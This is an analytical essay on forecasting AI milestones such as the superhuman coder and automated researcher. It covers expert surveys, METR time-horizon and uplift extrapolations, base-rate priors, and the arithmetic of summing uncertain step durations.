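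The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. For a forecaster who gave exactly these answers, the overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The experts put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065, so the overall median would fall in the late 2050s.

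*Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that a public forecasting site had a median of 2033 for AGI in February 2026. The site's definition includes general robotic skills, which the panel's definition leaves out, but does not mention long projects or new scientific insights. The site and the panel also have different forecasters, so wording explains only part of the gap between 2033 and 2050. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is better evidence of how wording can affect forecasts, because they assigned the questions at random.

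### Milestones passed without the expected sequel

Early AI researchers often treated chess as a test of general intelligence, and a win would be easy to recognise because matches were played in public under agreed rules. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions, which gave it no ability outside chess. An achievement is evidence of general ability only if no narrower method can produce it, and nobody knew that a narrower method could beat the world chess champion until someone found one.

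The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem in 2050, three years after they expected machines to be able to do every task better than people. One example was solving any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040.

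OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after that survey. The general ability that was expected to come first has not arrived. The 2023 respondents had expected machines to be able to wire a new house ten years before they could solve a problem like this, but electricians still do that work.

Some members of the institute's panel had recognised that mathematics might come early because it has a clear structure and people or programs can check the answers. Others thought that a Millennium Prize problem would need "entirely new architectures" or a kind of creativity that language models lack. They had treated solving such a problem as a sign of broader ability, much as early researchers had treated chess. But success in mathematics is stronger evidence about the automation of AI research than success in chess was, because language models that prove theorems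 can also write software, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

For the same milestone, panel members disagreed about how much help would count as "substantially" assisting. The milestone also has several possible dates. Some members gave low odds for 2027 and 2030 because the rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, so a solution published in September 2026 could not win before September 2028. The only Millennium Prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the proof was made public. A roadmap has to specify whether its date refers to the announcement, the check of the proof or the prize.

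Chess and mathematics both support a general objection to roadmaps, which is that once machines have closed the gaps on a forecaster's list, people discover gaps that nobody had listed. Critics raised this objection against AI 2027, a 2025 scenario whose forecasters had dated one milestone by listing what AI would still lack after mastering a set of research-engineering tests. The critics noted that the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas, and argued that any list built on tests will tend to omit abilities that are hard to test, such as judgment that depends on local knowledge.

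One of the forecasters replied that a machine could be a superhuman coder without much talent for new ideas, and that AI already had some of that talent. He also thought earlier tests had been more obviously far from the goal, though he accepted chess as a cautionary example.

If a list omits necessary steps, the total comes out too short. Such a list is therefore better for finding the earliest plausible date than the most likely one. Muehlhauser used it this way in 2015. He cited missing abilities such as long-term memory and hierarchical planning, and confidently predicted that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive within ten years, which proved correct. Even an earliest date, though, depends on every listed step being necessary.

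### Four milestones for automated AI research

AI researchers agree more about the order of events than about the dates. Most of those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a similar path. First, AI tools speed up researchers' work under close supervision. AI systems then handle parts of a project by themselves while people keep control of the overall direction, and eventually the systems run complete research cycles. The stages blend into one another, so none has an obvious arrival date.

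Forecasters have tried to define milestones more precisely. The AI 2027 scenario used the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and its forecasters later introduced the automated coder (AC) and top-expert-dominating AI.

| Milestone | Definition | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI does all the coding for AI research, far faster and more cheaply than the best engineers | Speed and price on public coding tasks, but not on a company's own code |
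| Automated coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs | Very little, since the company never has to make the choice |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI | Very little, for the same reason |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work | Most of it, field by field, once the public can use the system |

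Anthropic illustrates the trouble with AC. AI systems already write most of its new code, but that does not show whether the company would rather lose those systems or its human engineers. The engineers who write the rest and check the AIs' work might still be worth more than all the coding AIs. If the company dismissed them, outsiders would have better evidence that AC had arrived, but companies also dismiss people to save money.

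SAR is even harder to recognise, because it requires a comparison with excellent researchers who work without AI. Few of them will still work that way by the time the question matters, so even the company would have to guess whether it had reached SAR.

These two definitions improve on SC by accounting for gaps in ability that nobody has listed. Suppose a system passed every known coding test but could not tell which of two vague requests a colleague meant. It might look like a superhuman coder to anyone who relied on the tests. The company would notice that it still needed its engineers, so the system would not count as an automated coder. A forecaster therefore has to choose between a milestone that outsiders can partly test and one that better matches the event that matters.

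Top-expert-dominating AI is the milestone that outsiders could come closest to verifying. Lawyers, chemists and programmers could each compare a released system with the best people in their own field, leaving only the question of how many exceptions "virtually all" permits. But it is the broadest of the four and probably the last to arrive. By the time the public could confirm it, AI research might have been running without people for some time, especially if the company had kept its best system for internal use.

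### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him. Neither milestone's date is a median, because "plausible" doesn't specify a probability.

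OpenAI declared the first goal met on 6 September 2026, "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have.

The company published some of its evidence. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with an intern who works "under human direction", but another company with the same figure could decide that its own system did not yet qualify. The figure also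 covers only tasks of up to about a day, while the definition extends to several days.

Heavy use of AI agents does not show that a milestone has been reached. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This measures how long the agents ran, not the value of their work, and OpenAI cautions that research as a whole probably won't speed up as fast as such figures rise. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

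The goal for March 2028 is vaguer. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance AI and make it safer. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input than the intern needs, though that might still be a lot. Such a system could also be valuable without outperforming the best human researchers, so a forecaster should not read the 2028 goal as a date for SAR. For the goal to be a proper milestone, OpenAI would have to publish its criteria before 2028, including the required project length, success rate and maximum number of interventions, and let an outside evaluator run the test.

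## Estimating how long a single step will take

After defining a milestone, a forecaster must estimate how long it will take to reach. The estimate can come from an expert's judgement, a measured trend, or a base rate, which is how often similar efforts have succeeded. Most forecasts combine these sources, but each source depends on different assumptions and is prone to different errors.

### Expert judgement

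Nearly all the durations in Solomonoff's roadmap came from expert judgement. This method can supply a number for any step because it needs no data, but it depends on people who know a field also knowing how fast it will move. Experts with the same information often disagree by a large factor. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI 2027's superhuman coder would arrive, and one of the steps was for AI to learn to write software without automatic feedback. Jurkovic's median for that step was 3 months, Lifland's was 6 months, and two professional forecasters gave a combined estimate of 18 months.

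Judgement can also go out of date within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of software task that an AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Cotra extended the past trend to a little under 20 hours, raised the figure to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the result would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in March, a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

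That correction may have gone too far. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original median. It used a harder set of tasks, though, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The same thing happened with uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a factor of about 2 at Anthropic, though the company redacted most of the report's key evidence. Greenblatt underestimated the speed-up, but Solomonoff probably expected the general theory of problem solving too soon, so a forecaster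 can't correct for expert error by always moving the date in one direction.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters of automated coding most often use the trend in METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

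A simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Lifland and Jurkovic took from METR's data that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which makes b about 0.86. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon would then reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

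The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

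The people METR pays are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time. METR also chooses tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score, which most jobs don't have.

### A date from three numbers

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs the present horizon, the time it takes to double, and the horizon at which the milestone will have arrived:

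months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon required for SC was 1.5 months, and Lifland's was 10 years. Both used working time, in which a year is 2,000 hours, so these are about 250 hours and 20,000 hours.

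The first is 1,000 times the starting horizon, or 10.0 doublings, and the second is 80,000 times, or 16.3 doublings, so they differ by 6.3 doublings. The length of that gap in months depends on the doubling time. METR's data gave a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and about 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though from few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as a compromise.

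| Doubling time | SC at 1.5 months | SC at 10 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | January 2031 | September 2034 | 44 months |
| 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 | 28 months |
| 3.5 months | February 2028 | December 2029 | 22 months |

These dates are counted from March 2025 and assume a constant doubling time. The median dates Lifland and Jurkovic published using this method were both in 2027, mainly because their model also let the doubling time shrink.

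In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a 50% horizon of 27 hours. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is about 5.4 hours. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach Jurkovic's requirement in about July 2028 and Lifland's in about June 2030. The two dates are still nearly two years apart after twenty months of new measurements, because no measurement of current models shows what horizon SC requires.

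Lifland guessed that SC would need to handle real projects that take the best engineers about six months, then converted this to 10 years on METR's tasks. Those tasks are easier than real work of the same length because they come with clear feedback, and their human times are longer than an expert would need. When METR's contractors tried to fix problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who knew it. Jurkovic pointed out that the contractors had a horizon of only about 90 minutes on these tasks, since people also fail at long ones. An AI might therefore outperform people at much of the work long before its horizon reached several years.

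Lifland's 80% interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. The ends differ by a factor of 14,400, or 13.8 doublings, which would take a little over five years at 4.5 months each. If growth stays exponential at that rate, even this wide an interval leaves only moderate uncertainty about the date. If growth slowed, crossing the same range could take decades.

### Which part of the trend to trust

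An error in either horizon adds or subtracts a fixed number of months, but an error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so it changes the estimate more when the milestone is further away. The doubling time seems to be better measured than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less robust. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

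At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves a date by about four months. A 10% error in the doubling time moves Lifland's June 2030 date by about the same amount. Both shifts are small compared with the disagreement over the required horizon.

The reanalysis can't show whether the trend will continue. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. It did not use an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown, and until growth slows, any estimate of where such a curve levels off is almost arbitrary. Modis faced the same problem when choosing between two curves for historical milestones.

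The estimate also depends on which years the forecaster uses. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. Averaging over the years since 2019 assumes that this change was temporary, while using only recent years assumes that it will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that METR reported in November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

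### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

METR's original tasks were too short for current models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the first time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. When a model can do nearly all of them, few or no tasks are close to the length at which it would fail half the time, so that length has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks.

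The estimate for the 12-hour model that surprised Cotra had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12. At the current pace, that range covers 13 months of progress, so measuring a single model could not show whether AI was half a year ahead of the trend or half a year behind it. Cotra also noted that METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they would take a human instead of timing someone. Timing a task of several months would require a skilled person to spend several months on it.

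The update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, and the figure of 27 hours is for those whose answers can be checked. It also included work with no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to something like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

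A time horizon for checkable tasks could therefore keep doubling while the other abilities that a milestone requires improve more slowly. Internal data from OpenAI and Google give some idea of the difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, used these data to estimate the length of real research tasks that the companies' agents complete 80% of the time. It estimated about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

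If those ratios stayed constant, they would amount to only about five doublings, and a forecast that ignored them would be about a year and a half too early. According to the critique, the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If so, the forecast would have the wrong doubling time as well as the wrong starting point, and its error would keep growing.

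Progress looks better on tasks that agents do less reliably. OpenAI reported in November that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Real work is clearly harder for AI than METR's tasks, but how much harder, and whether the gap is growing, depends on the success rate that a milestone requires.

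### Extrapolating uplift instead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, changed its main method from extrapolating time horizons to extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give two reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The first is that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder (AC) would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The second is that forecasters disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. The uplift at which AC arrives is also a guess, but they consider it much less uncertain.

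An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The calculation has the same form as the one for horizons:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028, and AC would arrive in May 2028.

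The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at Kokotajlo's medians.

| Input changed | Months to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| Uplift at AC 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
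| Uplift at AC 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

A given proportional error matters most in the doubling time. Doubling it adds 21 months to the estimate, while doubling either the present excess or the excess required at AC shifts the date by one doubling time, or five months. But the present uplift is much more uncertain. Studies have produced values of both 1.04 and 4, and the excess over 1 differs between them by a factor of 75, which is enough to move AC by 31 months.

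The figure of 1.04 is the lower end of the uplift that METR measured in a study published in February 2026, and the upper end was 1.2. METR thought these results were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The results are also out of date under the model's own assumptions, since an uplift of 1.2 in February would have grown to about 1.4 by August. The figure of 4 is the geometric mean of answers to an April survey of Anthropic's staff, and people who use a tool every day can easily overestimate how much time it saves them. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and chose a value between 1.04 and 4. Greenblatt estimated an uplift of 1.7 for AI research as a whole, and Lifland and colleagues presume that the figure for coding alone would be higher.

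The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The second survey came just after an unusually strong model, and adjusting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. If staff exaggerated the excess by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time would still be right, but if growing enthusiasm made them exaggerate more in the second, it would be too short. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower than the surveys implied.

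The uplift at AC can't be measured yet. The group's full model, which simulates how AI takes over coding tasks of different difficulty, gives 32 in the median case, though Lifland and colleagues thought the true figure was probably a little lower. The date isn't very sensitive to this figure, and changes by less than four months between an uplift of 20 and one of 32.

Extrapolating time horizons and AI company revenue gave similar dates for AC. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, but the same three people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing beliefs. Their overall forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, still differ considerably, with median dates for AC of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They disagree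 more about how late AC could be. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that it comes after 2030, Halstead after 2050 and Lifland after 2070.

### Base rates when there is no trend

Some steps have no trend to extend. In 1985, for example, Solomonoff could not say what fraction of a general theory of problem solving researchers had found. In such cases a forecaster can at least count how many years people have tried without success.

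The simplest way to estimate how long a step will take is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) applied the rule to AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human and at no greater cost. If the trials start in 1956, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, and the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

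Davidson thought this was too high. With no failures yet, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year, and nobody should have given the Dartmouth workshop even odds of leading to AGI by 1957. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a "first-trial probability" that the forecaster chooses. If it is 1/N, Davidson's central version of the rule gives

chance of success in the next year = 1/(N + n)

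chance of success within the next m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. To choose a more reasonable value, Davidson looked at broader classes of events, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. These suggested a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100. If that probability is 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

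The 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, a fall of less than a fifth, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries would not be surprised to see none after 64 years. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. A forecaster who put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% would have needed to be very pessimistic already in 1956.

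AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computing power than in 1960, so Davidson also tried replacing the one-year trial with a fixed percentage increase in the total number of researcher-years, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so these definitions fit more trials into the years before 2036 and raise the probability.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
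|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The first-trial probability and the choice of trial each change the estimate severalfold. The start date matters less when a trial is a year, since moving it to 2000 raises the high estimate only from 9% to 12%. When a trial is a researcher-year, the same move raises it from 15% to 25%. Davidson combined the three kinds of trial with equal initial weights, put a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got an overall estimate of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036.

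Davidson also considered versions in which AGI requires several achievements, each with its own first-trial probability, either in any order or one after another. Requiring several achievements lowers the probability mainly in the early decades. Suppose, for simplicity, that each achievement has a fixed 1% chance per year. A project that needs one of them has a 10% chance of finishing within ten years, while a project that needs two, in any order, has a chance of about 1%. After 64 years without success, the chances of finishing within the next 16 years are much closer, at 15% and 10%, because one of the two achievements may well be complete by then. For this reason, Davidson's versions with several steps gave probabilities for 2036 similar to those from the versions with one.

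All of these versions ignore partial progress. On the central setting, six more years without AGI, from 2021 to 2026, would reduce the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, even though AI systems learned to write most of the code at leading AI companies during those years. Davidson meant the method to give forecasters a starting point that they would then adjust for such evidence. One reader raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson replied to similar concerns in the original work that the trials don't have to be real, because the method is just a convenient way to produce a reasonable distribution of waiting times.

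Solomonoff could have used such a distribution for the missing theory. By 1985 researchers had gone 29 years without finding it. The formulas give a median remaining wait of N + n − 1 years, which is 30 years with Laplace's rule and 128 years with a first-trial probability of 1/100. Both are much longer than the 7 years at the middle of Solomonoff's own range, and 41 years later experts still disagree about whether the theory exists. But the formulas assign so much probability to very long waits that the average wait is infinite. A forecaster who used them for even one step could not get a finite expected length for a roadmap by adding up the average waits.

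## Adding up steps whose lengths are unknown

Adding up the lengths of a roadmap's steps can go wrong even when every step has a finite expected length. The forecaster has to decide which number to add for each step and whether the steps come one after another. The AI 2027 forecast of April 2025 is a good example because Lifland and Jurkovic published an estimate and an 80% interval for every step.

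### Seven gaps before a superhuman coder

Besides extrapolating time horizons, they used a method called "benchmarks and gaps", which Lifland trusted more. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering tasks, each scored by a program. They treated the test as saturated once an AI averaged 1.5 on five of the seven tasks, about what they thought the best human could score in eight hours. The record in early 2025 was about 0.6.

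The AI 2027 forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, assuming that scores would level off at around 2.0, and the curve put saturation in 2026. But the simulation never used this curve, as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It used each forecaster's own guess at the saturation date. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The curve would have been weak evidence anyway, because its ceiling was also a guess, and with a ceiling of 1.4 no AI would ever have reached the 1.5 that counted as saturation.

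An AI that saturated RE-Bench would still fall short of a superhuman coder (SC), and Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven gaps between the two. Each gap ends with a milestone strictly harder than the one before, so the gaps have to close in order. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates. The table gives medians in months, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
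|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long coding projects that have clear instructions and tests | 18 [2–144] | 16 [1–125] | 12.7 [1.7–48] |
| Engineering complexity | Do so in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 [0.5–18] | 3 [0.5–18] | 11 [2.4–33.9] |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 [0.8–45] | 3 [0.5–18] | 18.3 [1.7–58] |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 [0.5–4] | 1.2 [0.5–3] | 2 [0.7–5.3] |
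| Specialization | Do the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 [0.5–6] | 0.4 [0.1–2] | 2.4 [0.5–4.7] |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 [1–48] | 6 [1–36] | 13.5 [4.5–36] |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 [1–30] | 3 [0.5–18] | 14.7 [2–58.8] |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The estimate of the first gap depends on the trend in time horizons. At the middle of Lifland's ranges, the 80% horizon grows from 2.7 to 89 hours, doubling every three months. That growth takes five doublings, or 15 months, while the full simulation gives 18 months.

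Most of the other gaps depend more on judgement. For feedback loops, Lifland started with 1 to 18 months, multiplied by a factor of 2 to 10, and then took 10 to 50% of the result. A chatbot combined these ranges into 0.8 to 45 months. If the three ranges were independent lognormal 80% intervals, their product would run from about 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of 4.2 months instead of 6. Lifland also later found a mistake in the reasoning about cost and speed. Correcting it would have changed that estimate from 6.9 months (about 0.6 years) to 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data.

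### Medians do not add

Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months, but this is not the median of the total. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) uses the example of a task that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. Its median is one week. Two such tasks have nine equally likely totals: 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3 and 4 weeks. The median total is 2.5 weeks, while the two medians add up to only 2.

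The total is longer because a slow step can add far more time than a fast one can save. With more steps, it is more likely that at least one will be very slow. If Lifland's seven gaps are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the top of its 80% interval is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

Means do add. For a lognormal distribution, an 80% interval and a median are enough to find the mean:

σ = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 2.563

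mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the duration, and 2.563 is the width of an 80% interval in standard deviations. For the time horizon gap, the ends of the interval differ by a factor of 72, so σ is 1.67 and the mean is 18 × 4.02, or about 72 months. Lifland and Jurkovic simulated this gap without assuming that it was lognormal. But the geometric midpoint of its interval is 17 months, close to the median of 18, so a lognormal is a reasonable approximation.

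| Lifland's gap | Median (months) | σ | Mean (months) | Share of the variance if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 | 1.67 | 72.4 | 88.9% |
| Engineering complexity | 3 | 1.40 | 8.0 | 0.4% |
| Feedback loops | 6 | 1.57 | 20.7 | 5.2% |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 | 0.81 | 1.9 | Under 0.1% |
| Specialization | 1.7 | 0.97 | 2.7 | Under 0.1% |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 1.51 | 21.6 | 4.6% |
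| Other gaps | 5.5 | 1.33 | 13.3 | 0.9% |
| Total | 42.5 (sum) | | 140.6 | 100% |

The mean total is therefore about 141 months, or nearly twelve years. The median total lies between the two sums, at about 77 months if the gaps are independent. A forecaster who added the medians and predicted 42.5 months would have a nearly 80% chance of being too early, even if every estimate in the list were perfectly calibrated.

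This mistake is common in ordinary project planning. Jørgensen, in *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, obtained estimates from 44 software companies and found only two that said what their estimates meant and added them properly. In his example, ten tasks will each most likely take 15 hours but have a mean of 20, and there is a 99% chance that they will take more than 150 hours in total.

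The time horizon gap makes up 42% of the sum of the medians but 89% of the variance, so it dominates this roadmap much as milestone B dominated Solomonoff's. Better estimates of the other six gaps would do little to narrow the forecast. In one of Bernhardsson's examples, three tasks each have a median of 1, with σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2. The 99th percentile is 108 for the total and 105 for the most uncertain task alone.

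The mean is also very sensitive to the width of the intervals. Jurkovic's medians add up to ten months less than Lifland's, but the same calculation gives a mean of about 137 months, close to Lifland's 141, because Jurkovic's interval for the time horizon gap is wider. If Lifland's 80% intervals were treated as 60% intervals, the medians could stay the same and the mean would rise to more than 700 months. Overconfidence on that scale is quite possible. In an earlier study that Jørgensen cites, software professionals gave ranges they were 90% sure or almost sure would contain the actual effort, but the ranges contained it only about 30% of the time. The median and interval of a simulated total depend less on the extreme tails, so they are safer to publish.

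### When slow steps come together

The 77-month median assumes that the lengths of the steps are independent. Lifland and Jurkovic thought this unlikely, since whatever makes one ability hard for AI to learn may make others hard too. They gave the lengths a correlation of 0.7, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

| Total of Lifland's gaps (months) | Independent gaps | Perfectly correlated gaps |
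|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of less than | about 30 | 6 |
| Median | about 77 | 42.5 |
| Mean | 141 | 141 |
| 10% chance of more than | about 260 | 295 |

With perfect correlation, every gap falls at the same percentile of its own distribution. If one gap takes its median time, they all do, so the median total is the sum of the medians, 42.5 months. Positive correlation therefore makes the total more uncertain and moves its median earlier, but leaves the mean unchanged. With a correlation of 0.7, the model's results fall between the two columns.

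Adding correlation barely changes the median in most cost estimates, because the ranges are much narrower. *Correlation between Cost Elements*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes an aircraft whose estimated cost had a median of $2.611 billion. Adding a correlation of 0.9 between related parts raised the median to $2.612 billion, while the 80th percentile rose by $24 million.

Forecasters usually have to guess the correlation. A handbook that GAO cites uses 0.3 when estimators have nothing better, and mentions academic suggestions of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.63. Lifland and Jurkovic use 0.7, which is higher than all of these. Their figure may be right for closely related coding abilities, but nobody can calculate it without a record of how similar gaps closed, and no such record exists.

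### From months of progress to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic measured the gaps in months of progress at the 2024 rate. If AI speeds up AI research along the way, a month's worth of progress takes less than a calendar month. Lifland's median estimate was that SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. The model raised this multiplier step by step as the gaps closed.

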